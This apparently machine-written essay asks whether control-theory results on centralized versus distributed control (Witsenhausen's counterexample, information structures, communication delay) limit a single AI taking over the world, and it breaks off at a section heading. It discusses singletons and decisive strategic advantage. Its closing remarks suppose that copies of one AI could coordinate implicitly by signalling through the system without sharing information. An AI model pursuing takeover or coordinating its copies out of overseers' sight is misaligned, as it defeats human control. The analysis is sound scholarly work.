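# Formal limits on centralized control and what they imply for AI takeover by a single agent

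## Singletons, decisive advantage and information structures

Control theory, computer science and economics have formal results on when a single decision-maker with all the available information does better than many who each have part of it. Engineers needed these results for power grids and communication networks, and economists for firms and planned economies. The same comparison comes up in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers think one AI system could gain a large enough lead over humans and other machines to take control of the world. Any limits on central control may also limit such a takeover. Whether they do depends a good deal on the definition of "a single agent", and people who write about takeover do not always use the term as control engineers do.

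### World orders with one agency at the top

The end state of such a takeover is usually called a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

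Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than humans at practically every intellectual task) that nobody could thwart. A singleton doesn't need a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, the cultures and their common values would together count as the "agency" in the definition. A moral code that its followers enforce on one another would also qualify if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. All these examples could solve global coordination problems, such as how to stop an arms race. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

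A singleton may contain any number of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom also remarks that wider use of cryptography could obstruct singletons that rely on strong centralized control, which implies that some would not rely on it. On the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the term requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. Other writers use the word more narrowly. In *Paths to singleton*, an outline of how the arrival of advanced AI might go, a singleton is one superintelligent agent that "controls everything". On Bostrom's definition, a state, an AI or a coordinated group can be a singleton, but the narrower usage leaves out the group.

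Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds the term "decisive strategic advantage": a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The advantage is relative to the holder's situation. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

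A singleton is one outcome that an agent with a decisive strategic advantage might bring about. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which the leader uses threats or military action to stop all other AI programs. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent leader would probably take some such step, while *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that an AI would not necessarily want power over the world. A singleton could also form without anyone having a decisive advantage, for example through converging values. The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers persist and none dominates. *Paths to singleton* describes the present world as a potentially unstable multipolar arrangement.

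### Heating a building

None of these definitions specifies how the agency at the top gathers information or where it makes decisions. Control theory has precise terms for both, which a heating system can illustrate.

Suppose a building has many rooms, each with a thermometer and a radiator valve, and one boiler supplies them all. The *state* is everything about the building at a given moment that affects what happens next, mainly the temperatures of the rooms and walls. *Disturbances* are influences from outside the heating system, like a cold wind or an open window. An *observation* is a thermometer reading, which may be slightly wrong, and an *action* is a valve setting. A *policy* is a rule that turns the available readings into a valve setting. The *cost* is a number that measures how badly things went, such as the squared difference between each room's temperature and 20 °C, summed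 over rooms and hours, plus the price of the fuel. A *controller* is anything that observes a system and acts on it to keep such a cost low, whether a thermostat or a caretaker who walks round with a thermometer.

In symbols, the state *x* changes from one period to the next as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where *u* is the list of valve settings and *w* the disturbance. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, set out a general version with any number of observation posts and control stations. Station *k* acts by a policy γₖ, so that

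uₖ(t) = γₖ(Iₖ(t)),

where Iₖ(t) is whatever portion of the earlier observations and actions is available to that station at time *t*. The problem is to find the set of policies with the lowest expected cost over the whole run. The physics sits in *f* and the aim sits in the cost. The terms Iₖ are a separate ingredient, and an engineer can change them (by laying a cable, say) while the building and the aim stay exactly as they were.

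That ingredient is the information structure, which *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni, 2026) describes as "who knows what". *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) adds "and when". The information structure includes what each controller knows of the others' observations and actions. Under *centralized control*, all readings go to one place, such as a computer in the basement, and a policy there sets every valve. Under *decentralized control*, several controllers each act on partly different information. *Team Decision Theory*, by Mahajan and Yüksel, gives the example of a large power grid with many coupled generators.

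If the walls insulate perfectly, the heat in room 3 has no effect on the thermometer in room 4, and the information structure is *static*, which means no controller's action changes what another observes. Real walls leak heat, which makes the structure *dynamic*. A dynamic structure is *classical* if each controller also has all the information of those that acted before it. It is *nonclassical* if the controller in room 4 detects heat from room 3 but lacks the reading that prompted the heating. The valve in room 3 then both heats the building and changes what the next controller observes. Control theorists call it signalling when a controller acts partly to change what the next one observes.

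In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) extend a well-known two-step problem to longer chains of controllers. To isolate the effect of information, they keep the dynamics and the cost function the same but give the later controllers everything the earlier ones observed. Any difference in the lowest achievable cost must then come from the information structure.

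Thermostats designed for the same objective form a *team*. Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may act on different information. If tenants set the valves instead, and each cares only about the comfort of one room, their objectives differ and the problem is a *game*. Teams are the simpler case. Mahajan (2014), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, notes that team members can rely on every agreement they make beforehand and have no winnings to divide. Their main difficulty is finding the policies that are best for the team.

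### Three things "one agent" can mean

Someone who calls a system "one unified agent" may mean that it has one objective, one pool of information, or one place where it makes decisions. People probably confuse these because a person normally has all three, more or less, but a system such as a building can have one without the others.

We can calculate the difference in a simplified building with two rooms. Each hour, each room is cold with probability one half, independently of the other room and of earlier hours. The boiler can properly heat only one room at a time. Sending all the heat to a cold room adds 4 points of comfort. If both valves are open, the heat divides evenly and each cold room adds 1 point. Heating a warm room adds nothing.

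In the first case, a computer in the basement receives both readings at once, so it can send all the heat to a cold room whenever there is one. At least one room is cold in three hours out of four, so the average is 3 points an hour.

Without the computer, the building has two thermostats, each of which reads only its own room. The installer programs both with the same objective, to maximize the building's total points. Their best policy is for each to open its valve whenever its room is cold. In half of all hours, exactly one room is cold and earns 4 points. In a quarter, both are cold and earn 1 point each, so the average is 2.5 points per hour. Keeping one valve shut permanently would avoid the clashes but lower the average to 2. This building has one objective but lacks the other two kinds of unity.

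Suppose a wire now connects the thermostats, so that each has both readings, and the installer adds a rule that room 1 is heated first when both rooms are cold. The average returns to 3 without a central computer. Even though the thermostats have the same objective and the same information, the rule must be set beforehand. If each thermostat were instead set to keep its own valve shut when both rooms were cold, neither room would be heated whenever both needed it.

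In the next case, two tenants are in charge. Both can see both readings, but each wants only their own room warm. When both rooms are cold, a tenant who opens their valve gets 1 point if the neighbour's valve is open and 4 if it is shut, while a tenant who keeps theirs shut gets nothing either way. Both therefore open their valves, and the average is again 2.5, this time because their aims conflict.

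In the final case, the basement computer is back, but its readings arrive an hour late. Each room turns cold or warm independently of the hour before, so old readings are useless and the best policy is to heat one room whatever they show. This averages 2 points, less than the two isolated thermostats score.

| Arrangement | Objectives | Information | Places of decision | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
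| Computer with prompt readings | one | pooled | one | 3 |
| Thermostats with a wire between them | one | pooled | two | 3 |
| Thermostats without a wire | one | separate | two | 2.5 |
| Tenants who see both readings | two | pooled | two | 2.5 |
| Computer with hour-old readings | one | pooled, late | one | 2 |

The sizes of these gaps depend on invented numbers, but the pattern holds more generally and explains why the question "can one agent beat many?" has no single answer.

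If "one agent" means one objective, the comparison is between a team and a game. Judged by the total for the building, the best team policy is never worse than what self-interested tenants would do with the same information, because the team could always copy them. If "one agent" means one pool of information, the comparison is between a team with more readings and the same team with fewer. Extra readings that arrive promptly and use no resources cannot make the best policy worse, since the team can ignore them, but they may be worth nothing. For example, the wire is useless if each room has its own boiler. If "one agent" means one place of decision, it makes no difference in the ideal case, where all controllers have the same information at the same moment and unlimited computing power, because each can work out the whole plan and carry out its own part. Once messages take time, computation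 uses resources or equipment fails, deciding in one place can help or hurt.

Mixed arrangements are also common. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies an organization in which a resource manager allocates resources using full information, while the managers of the separate processes make their own decisions using local information. In the building example, a central computer would divide the boiler's output between floors and leave the valves to the thermostats. Insisting that such a system is either one agent or many would be odd.

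Arguments about AI takeover often pass over these distinctions. *Paths to singleton* is unusual in stating, as a background assumption, that agents with the same utility function (in effect, the same objective) "will coordinate well enough that they can effectively be treated as" a single agent. In the two-room building, that assumption is off by half a point when there is no wire and correct when there is one. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires a weaker condition, that agency at the highest level be coherent enough to fend off threats and control what matters. An AI running as thousands of copies in different places, each with its own data but all with the same goal, could meet that condition and still be what engineers call a decentralized team.

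That leaves two separate questions for the evidence. The first is whether central control outperforms distributed control of the same system. This comparison holds the system and the cost function fixed, as in the two rooms, and changes the information or where decisions are made. The second is whether the answer bears on whether one AI could take over. A takeover is a contest between parties with different objectives, any of which may or may not run its own affairs centrally, so a result about the best way to heat one building bears on takeover only with further argument.

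## Theorems on the value of pooled information

In the ideal case where gathering all the controllers' information in one place takes no time and uses no resources, the best central policy for a system does at least as well as the best decentralized one.

The proof is short. Take any set of decentralized policies, in which controller *i* turns its own information Iᵢ into an action γᵢ(Iᵢ). A central controller has I₁, I₂ and all the rest, so it can work out γ₁(I₁), γ₂(I₂) and so on, and set every action exactly as the separate controllers would have. The system then behaves in the same way and the cost is the same. Every decentralized policy is therefore open to the central controller too, along with many others that combine the readings. The minimum over a larger set of options cannot be higher than the minimum over part of it, so

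J(central) ≤ J(decentralized),

where each J is the lowest achievable expected cost.

The proof holds for any dynamics, any cost function and any number of controllers. It assumes that the readings arrive in time, that collecting them adds nothing to the cost function, and that the central controller finds its best policy. In the two-room building with hour-old readings, the proof fails at its first step because the computer lacks the current temperatures and so cannot copy the thermostats. The inequality also does not show how large the gap is.

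Zhu and Başar prove a longer version for their chain of controllers, in which each one acts on the state that the previous one left behind:

J(pooled) ≤ J(separate) ≤ J(linear) ≤ J(idle).

In the pooled case, every controller has its own readings and all those of its predecessors, while in the separate case it has only its own. The linear case also requires the action of every controller before the last to be a fixed multiple of what it reads. In the idle case, those controllers do nothing. Each case permits fewer policies than the one before it, so the lowest cost can only stay the same or rise.

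Engineers also use the inequality to judge designs. Lin and Bitar (2017), in *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems*, give the controllers in a decentralized problem extra information to make it easier to solve. The optimal cost of the easier problem is a lower bound on the cost of the original. If a practical design comes close to that bound, no other design can do much better.

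### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The best-known example of a gap is a problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. Control theorists already had a complete solution for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian (normally distributed) disturbances when a single controller has full memory. The best policy in that case is linear. Witsenhausen showed that with several controllers, the best policy can be nonlinear.

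His problem has two controllers and one number as its state. The initial state x₀ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it. The second observes the result through noise of standard deviation 1, and subtracts u₂:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁,  y = x₁ + noise,  x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

The cost is E[k²u₁² + x₂²], where E is the average over all the random quantities. The aim is to bring the final state x₂ close to zero without large actions by the first controller. The first controller has perfect information but its actions add to the cost, while the second controller's actions do not add to the cost but rely on a noisy measurement, y. The information structure is nonclassical because u₁ affects y and the second controller does not receive x₀.

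Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so a push of one unit adds 0.04 to the cost. Pooling information makes the problem trivial. If the second controller also receives x₀, the first can leave the state unchanged and the second can subtract x₀, which gives a cost of 0.

Without x₀, the second controller has to estimate x₁ from y. If x₁ is normal with variance v and the noise has variance 1, the best estimate has an average squared error of v/(1 + v). If the first controller does nothing, v is 25 and the cost is 25/26, about 0.962. If it cancels the state outright, no error remains, but the cost of the effort is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

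A linear policy for the first controller shrinks the state to x₁ = αx₀. Its effort costs 0.04 × 25 × (1 − α)², which is just (1 − α)², and the variance of x₁ is 25α². The total is therefore

J(α) = (1 − α)² + 25α²/(1 + 25α²).

This has two equally good minima, both with a cost of 0.96. At α ≈ 0.958 the first controller does almost nothing, and at α ≈ 0.042 it almost cancels the state. Zhu and Başar prove that the best linear cost is exactly 1 − k² whenever kσ = 1 and k is below one half, as is the case here. The best linear policy therefore lowers the cost by only 0.16% compared with leaving the first controller idle.

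Now suppose the first controller moves the state to +5 whenever x₀ is positive and to −5 whenever it is negative. The average squared push is 25 − 10 E|x₀| + 25. Since E|x₀| is 5√(2/π), or about 3.99, this comes to 10.1, which adds 0.404 to the total. The second controller then only has to tell +5 from −5, and it will confuse them only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. The final error is about 0.00002, so the total is still 0.404, well under half the total for the best linear policy.

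Moving the two points from ±5 to ±4 lowers the total to about 0.365, which is close to the best that Zhu and Başar found for any two-point policy. Adding more points lowers the total further, because the nearest one is then usually closer and takes less effort to reach. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2020), in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*, list the levels of an earlier seven-step solution by Lee, Lau and Ho: 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. With levels about 6.5 apart, the noise carries the reading past a midpoint roughly once in 870 cases, so the second controller makes some mistakes, but the saving in effort outweighs them and the total is about 0.167.

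Later work has improved on this only slightly. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, reached 0.16692462. They hold one controller's policy fixed, compute the best reply for the other, then swap the two and repeat. They start with a heavy penalty on effort (k = 3) and lower k in stages to 0.2. Their method assumes nothing about the shape of the policies, yet a staircase appears once k falls to between 0.6 and 0.4. According to *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems* (2019), an algorithm from 2017 outperformed all previous attempts, but the result is still about 0.167.

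| Policy at k = 0.2, σ = 5 | Effort | Final error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller cancels the state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First controller idle | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear policy (α ≈ 0.958) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two points at ±5 | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| Two points at ±4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Staircase of Kron and colleagues | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |
| Pooled information | 0 | 0 | 0 |

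Nobody knows the exact minimum cost for separate controllers, but it is above 0. A cost of 0 would require the first controller never to act and the second never to err, and the noise makes that impossible. In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) derived a lower bound on the cost of any pair of policies. They found numerically that the cost of policies with evenly spaced levels is never more than eight times the bound. For the benchmark, this puts the true minimum between about 0.02 and 0.167.

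### Signalling through the state

Under the two-point policy, the first controller incurs a penalty of 0.404 for moving the state, yet the state ends up no closer to zero on average, since the mean of x₁² is 25, the same as before the move. The move helps only by making the state easy for the second controller to estimate.

Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, call this signalling implicit communication, because the controllers have no channel between them apart from the system they control. A linear policy is bad at it because multiplying a normally distributed state by a constant leaves it normally distributed. The bell curve becomes narrower or wider, but it still has no gaps to help the second controller tell one value from another.

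Signalling also depends on prior agreement, because the second controller can decode a staircase only if it knows where the steps are. If the first controller moves the state to ±5 while the second expects ±4, the final state is almost always off by 1 and the total cost is about 1.4, worse than if the first had done nothing. Separate organizations would have to arrange this agreement, but copies of one AI program could have it from the start, because each copy can compute what the others would do with a given reading.

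Grover and colleagues credit the control theorists Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai with proving that, for suitable values of k and σ, the cost of the best linear policy can exceed that of a staircase policy by any factor. Grover and Sahai study a version with bounded noise in which the argument takes only a few lines. Let the noise be uniform between −√3 and √3, which also gives it a variance of 1, and let the first controller move the state to the nearest of a series of levels 2√3 apart. It never moves the state by more than √3, so the cost of its effort is at most 3k². The noise never carries the reading past the midpoint between two levels, so the second controller always identifies the level and the final error is 0.

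When both controllers are linear, the cost depends only on the variances, so the lowest cost they can achieve is the same as with Gaussian noise. If σ = 1/k, that cost is 1 − k². The linear policies are therefore worse by a factor of at least (1 − k²)/(3k²). This factor is 8 when k is 0.2 and over 3,000 when k is 0.01, and it grows without limit as k approaches zero.

Gaussian noise has no upper bound, so some mistakes are unavoidable. But as k falls, the designer can space the levels slightly further apart, and both the effort and the error then shrink towards zero. Grover and colleagues give the case k = 0.01 and σ = 500, where the best linear policy has a cost close to 1. Levels about 9.92 apart reduce the cost to 0.00089, which is less than a thousandth of the linear cost and within a factor of three of their lower bound.

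Pooled information would still do better, since it incurs no loss, but its absolute advantage has become very small. When signalling takes little effort, a team can make up for nearly all the information it did not share.

Linear policies are optimal for other parameters, and Lu and Li (2026) prove exactly which ones in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. If σ is at most one half, the initial state varies so little that a linear policy is optimal for every k. For larger σ, nonlinear policies do better when k is below a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above the benchmark value of k = 0.2.

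This region is larger than people had thought. Telsang and colleagues treated k = 1 with σ = 5 as a case where linear policies were known to be optimal, and the policies they computed looked linear. The new boundary shows that linear policies are not optimal in this case. Any gain from nonlinearity there is probably too small for their numerical method to detect.

Lu and Li also explain why nobody found a neat formula for the best policy. In the nonlinear region, the ratio x₁/x₀ does not approach a limit as x₀ grows. This rules out every function in a large "tame" class, which includes anything built from finitely many polynomial pieces. A simple staircase may still perform nearly as well as the exact optimum. Wu and Verdú had shown in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that the optimal x₁ is strictly increasing in x₀, so the steps cannot be perfectly flat, and the steps Kron and colleagues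 computed do slope slightly.

### When separate controllers are easy to design

Witsenhausen's problem is hard because one controller's action changes what the other observes. Without that feature, separate information causes much less trouble.

Suppose the demand for electricity differs from its forecast by a random amount θ, with variance 1. Two power stations each have their own reading of θ, with independent errors of variance 1, and choose extra outputs u₁ and u₂ to minimize the mean squared error E[(θ − u₁ − u₂)²]. If each station produces a third of its reading, neither can reduce the error by changing its own rule alone, and the error is 1/3. A central operator with both readings would estimate θ as a third of their sum, which the stations already produce together, so pooling the readings would not reduce the error.

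Pooling has some value if each station also has a running cost equal to the square of its output. Each station then does best to produce a fifth of its reading, which gives a total cost of 0.6, compared with 0.556 under a central operator. The operator does better because it can divide the work evenly, whereas a station with an unusually high reading produces more than an equal share.

This is a static team, since neither station's output affects the other's reading. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) sets out a theorem that Radner proved for such teams and others later extended. It concerns "person-by-person optimal" policies, where no member can improve the result by changing only its own policy. This is generally a weak property. If two friends who want to meet both go to the worse of two cafés, their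 choices are person-by-person optimal, because neither can do better by switching alone. By Radner's theorem, person-by-person optimal policies are best for the whole team if the team is static, its cost is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate hollows), and some technical conditions hold. If the cost is quadratic and the uncertainty Gaussian, these policies are also linear.

A designer of such a team can improve one member at a time and trust the result. In Witsenhausen's problem, the same procedure may get stuck in one of many local minima, which is why Kron and colleagues had to approach k = 0.2 so gradually.

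Yüksel and Saldi also prove that a static team gains nothing from a shared source of randomness that is independent of the system. For example, letting both power stations see the same coin toss would not improve the best performance they could achieve.

Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu extended this result to some dynamic teams in 1972. An information structure is *partially nested* if, whenever one controller's action affects what another observes, the second also has the information the first acted on. This requires less than a classical structure does, because a controller doesn't need information from controllers whose actions don't affect its readings. In the heated building, the thermostat in room 4 would need the readings from room 3, whose heat leaks through the wall, but not those from the far end of the corridor.

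Partial nesting removes the reason to signal. The controller in room 4 knows room 3's policy and reading, so it can calculate how much heat came through the wall and subtract it, which leaves a static team problem. Ho and Chu showed that linear policies are optimal for partially nested teams with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian disturbances. For the class of systems they study, Lin and Bitar showed that the design problem, rewritten as a static team, is convex if and only if the information structure is partially nested.

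Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall found a related condition, *quadratic invariance*, for linear controllers. Let G describe how actions affect readings, let K be a controller that turns readings into actions, and let S be the set of controllers that respect the limits on who has which information. S is quadratically invariant if KGK belongs to S for every K in S. The product KGK describes a chain in which a reading leads to an action, the action changes another reading through the physical system, and that reading leads to a further action. The condition holds if such chains never make an action depend on a reading that its controller lacks. Finding the best linear controller in S is then a convex problem.

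For controllers spread over a network, this has a simple physical meaning. The condition holds if the controllers can send messages to one another at least as fast as the effects of their actions spread through the system. Heat takes minutes to cross a wall and a message takes milliseconds, so a building with wires between its thermostats would pass easily. (What delay does to control when messages are slower is a separate matter.)

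Results like these led the control theorist John Doyle to question whether Witsenhausen's problem was relevant. Engineers can usually install a wire, and linear controllers are optimal when the link is perfect and extremely fast. On this view, the problem is hard only because it forbids such a link. Grover and Sahai reply that real links have limited capacity and sometimes fail, and that the difficulty returns as soon as the link is imperfect. They report that for any link of finite capacity, signalling through the state can beat linear policies by an arbitrarily large factor. This is because a linear policy uses the link to send the leading digits of the state, which the second controller could mostly work out from its own reading.

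Doyle also questioned the choice of cost. Rotkowitz had shown that linear policies are optimal in Witsenhausen's problem if the designer assumes nothing about the size of the disturbances and guards against the worst ratio of cost to disturbance. Grover and Sahai answer that engineers usually have at least a rough idea of how large the noise can be. If the designer knows a bound on the noise, staircase policies can again outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor, even when the noise and the initial state take their worst values. Both of Doyle's objections seem right about particular systems, but neither shows that signalling is just a mathematical curiosity.

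When no such condition holds, theorists can still turn a team problem into a problem for one decision-maker by the *common-information approach*. They separate what all the controllers know from what each knows privately, and imagine a coordinator who has only the common information. The coordinator gives each controller a rule for turning private information into an action, such as "open the valve if your room is cold". Nobody has to build the coordinator, because every controller has the common information and can work out the same rules alone. The standard methods for a single decision-maker then apply, but the coordinator must choose among rules, which are far more numerous than actions. It must also track probabilities for everything private, and these can form an infinite-dimensional object.

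*Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) applies this approach to teams that incur a penalty for sharing information. Suppose one agent's actions don't affect what another observes, and the first agent starts to announce its actions. The second agent's information now depends on those actions, but it may still lack the readings behind them, so the information structure may no longer be partially nested. You and Zhang construct cases in which the optimal policy then becomes nonlinear or ceases to exist. Sharing everything avoids this problem. The comparison result still holds, so extra information cannot worsen the best achievable performance if sharing it carries no penalty, but it can make a good policy much harder to find.

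### Chains of three or more controllers

In Witsenhausen's problem one controller signals and the other only reads. With three controllers in a row, the middle one must do both with a single action. It reads a noisy measurement of the state that the first left behind, and its change to the state is also its message to the third. Zhu and Başar study such chains of any length.

The best result can be calculated exactly if every controller before the last is linear. The state then stays normally distributed along the chain, so its variance summarizes the effect of all the earlier controllers. Finding the best policy means choosing how much variance to pass on at each step. A controller in the middle of the chain should always move the state towards zero by some fraction of its reading. If it receives a state of variance P through noise of variance R, that fraction is at most P/(P + R).

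The three-controller version keeps the benchmark values, with k = 0.2 for the first two controllers and noise of variance 1 at both links. The paper finds three policies that no small adjustment can improve. In one, the first controller cancels nearly all of the state, and in another, the first two do almost nothing and leave nearly all of the control to the third. Both policies cost 0.958. In the third policy, a relay, the first controller removes about half of the state and the second subtracts three quarters of its measurement. This policy costs about 0.901, which is 6.3% better than leaving the first two controllers idle.

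The relay is the best of the three linear policies only when the initial variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Outside that range, the best linear policy switches abruptly to one of the others. Doubling the noise at the first link raises the relay's cost to 0.999. So a small change in the environment can make a completely different division of labour best, and a team that adjusted its policies gradually would miss it. Zhu and Başar prove that linear signalling is useless in a chain of any length when the initial state is very uncertain, because its cost approaches that of leaving every controller but the last idle.

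These limits apply to linear signalling, and nonlinear policies can do far better here too. If the middle controller does nothing, the chain of three reduces to Witsenhausen's problem, so a staircase policy achieves a cost of 0.167, compared with 0.901 for the relay. It is unknown how much further a better policy for the middle controller could lower the cost. With pooled information, the cost is 0 for a chain of any length, as long as the cost includes only the effort and the final state.

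### What the counterexample implies about central control

In Witsenhausen's problem, a central controller achieves a loss of 0, which no distributed policy can match. Two controllers that never exchange a message can achieve a loss of 0.167, compared with 0.96 under the standard methods of the time. Both of these figures are for separate controllers, with the same information available in each case. The conjecture that Witsenhausen refuted was about the shape of the best policy, so his result is not evidence against central control.

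The result does weaken the case for central control in one respect, because it shows that pooling is worth less than an analysis of linear policies suggests. Such an analysis would value a perfect wire between the controllers at 0.96 per run, but the wire is worth at most 0.167 to a team that uses a good staircase policy. Grover and Sahai similarly suggest that nonlinear control may make a high-quality link unnecessary in engineering. If the wire costs more to install and run than it saves, the distributed team is the better choice. This doesn't contradict the comparison result, which assumes that pooling is free.

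The gap also depends heavily on the cost function. Witsenhausen's version has no penalty on x₁, so the first controller can signal freely and a central controller can leave all the work to the second step, where control adds no cost. If x₁² instead counts as much as x₂², the lowest cost with pooled information is 25 × 0.04/1.04, or 0.962, by Zhu and Başar's formula. A linear policy without pooling, in which the first controller removes about 98% of the state, costs 0.980. Pooling therefore lowers the cost by at most 0.02, about 2% of the total. When errors do harm immediately, the controller that sees them first has to correct them, and what the others know matters little.

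Separate information is also hard to use well. A student can solve the pooled version of Witsenhausen's problem in one line, but specialists have worked on the separate version for over half a century. Dynamic programming, the usual method for problems in stages, does not apply to it, which Telsang and colleagues attribute to the second controller not having the first one's observation. Even a team whose members have identical goals may therefore fall well short of the best it could do, because nobody has found the right policies.

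An AI that ran as many copies with one goal would be in the same position. If the copies could not share their readings, they might recover much of the loss by acting in ways the others could interpret, but nothing in Witsenhausen's problem suggests that separation would help them.

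## Theorems on delay, distance and broken links

The comparison result, by which a central controller does at least as well as separate ones, assumes that every reading arrives in time to be useful. Real messages take time, and a controller that collects more of them may have to wait longer for each one. Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2023), in *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?*, work out the consequences for a network of controllers that try to keep their states equal. They split the total variance (the average squared error, added up over the network) into two terms:

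J_total(n) = J_network(n) + J_latency(n).

Here n is the distance over which the controllers exchange readings. As n grows, the network term falls because each controller has more information, but the latency term rises because more links mean longer delays. If delays grow fast enough, the total is lowest when each controller uses readings from only a few neighbours.

### A single loop with a delay

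The effect of latency is easiest to see with one controller and one number to keep near zero, such as the gap between a room's temperature and 20 °C. Random disturbances push this error x about and add a variance of 1 per unit of time. The controller pushes back in proportion to the latest reading it has, which is τ out of date:

rate of change of x(t) = −λ x(t − τ) + disturbance.

The number λ is the *gain*, or how strongly the controller reacts. Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2021), in *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency*, point out that without a delay, the designer can keep raising the gain and the variance will keep falling. With a delay, a strong reaction to an old reading overshoots. When λτ = π/2, or about 1.57, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late and keeps the error swinging back and forth at a constant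 size. At any higher gain, the swings grow without limit.

The variance below that limit has an exact formula, which Küchler and Mensch published in 1992. It takes only a few lines to derive. Let R(s) be the average product of the errors at two moments s apart, so that R(0) is the variance σ². In a steady state, the feedback must remove as much variance as the disturbances add, which means 2λR(τ) = 1. For s between 0 and τ, the equation of motion gives R′(s) = −λR(τ − s). Differentiating once more gives R″(s) = −λ²R(s), so R is a mixture of a cosine and a sine:

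R(s) = σ² cos λs − (1/2λ) sin λs.

The coefficient of the sine comes from the slope at s = 0, which is −λR(τ) = −1/2. Setting s = τ and using R(τ) = 1/(2λ) gives

σ² = (1 + sin λτ) / (2λ cos λτ).

If the gain is very low, errors accumulate uncorrected, and if λτ is close to π/2, the controller itself causes large swings. The variance is lowest when λτ = cos(λτ), which gives λτ ≈ 0.739. This minimum variance is about 1.53τ, so it is proportional to the delay.

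| | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at which the loop becomes unstable | 1.57 | 0.157 |
| Best gain | 0.739 | 0.0739 |
| Lowest variance | 1.53 | 15.3 |
| Typical error (square root of the variance) | 1.24 | 3.91 |

A controller with a delay of 10 has to react a tenth as strongly as one with a delay of 1. With the gain that suits the shorter delay, λτ would be 7.39 and the loop would be highly unstable.

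Part of the penalty arises because this simple controller ignores corrections it has already sent but whose effects have not yet shown up in its readings. A controller that records those corrections can allow for them, and its variance approaches τ as the gain rises. No controller can get below τ, because disturbances from the last τ units of time have already moved x but have not yet shown up in any reading. With a delay of 10, even the best possible controller therefore has a variance of 10, compared with 1.53 for a simple one with a delay of 1.

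If only the room's own temperature mattered, a thermostat with a delay of 1 would control it much better than a distant computer with a delay of 10. But the thermostat lacks information about the other rooms.

### Fifty machines in a ring

Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato's main example has 50 agents in a ring. We can picture them as computers whose workloads vary at random. To keep the loads equal, each computer compares its load with those of the n nearest computers on either side and adjusts it in proportion to the differences.

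Any uneven pattern of loads is a sum of 49 waves around the ring, and each wave behaves like a single delayed loop with its own λ. If every wave had the ideal value, λτ = 0.739, the total variance would be the latency term, 49 × 1.53τ, or about 75τ. When every machine receives readings from all the others, the designer can give all the waves practically the same λ, and the network term vanishes.

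When each machine receives load data from only its two immediate neighbours, the waves have very different values of λ. In the longest wave, one side of the ring has too much work and the other too little, but adjacent machines have almost equal loads, so they correct the imbalance very slowly. A higher gain would speed this up, but the shortest wave, in which heavy and light loads alternate, becomes unstable once the gain on each neighbour reaches π/(8τ). Even at that limit, the longest wave has a λτ of only 0.0062 and a variance of about 81τ, over fifty times the ideal. With the best gain, the total variance for the ring is about 360τ, of which 75τ comes from latency and 285τ from limiting each machine to its neighbours' data.

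With equal delays, pooling all the readings lowers the variance nearly fivefold. Pooling still helps as long as its delay is less than about 4.8 times the delay between neighbours. If the delay is instead proportional to n, collecting readings from 24 machines on each side makes it 24 times as long, and the total rises to about 1,800τ. Ballotta and colleagues find that n = 2 is best under proportional delays, with each machine using readings from the two nearest machines on each side.

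The best n depends on the model's assumptions. If the delay grows only as the square root of n, more links are worth having. If the agents have inertia, as vehicles do, readings from immediate neighbours alone work best in one version of the model. In a randomly connected network, the best range was two hops. Ballotta, in *On the Optimality of Sparse Feedback Control Under Architecture-Dependent Communication Delays*, adds that random disturbances appear to require sparser networks. The formula for the two terms holds exactly for a ring of simple agents, and the other cases rest on numerical calculations.

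### Why more links can hurt

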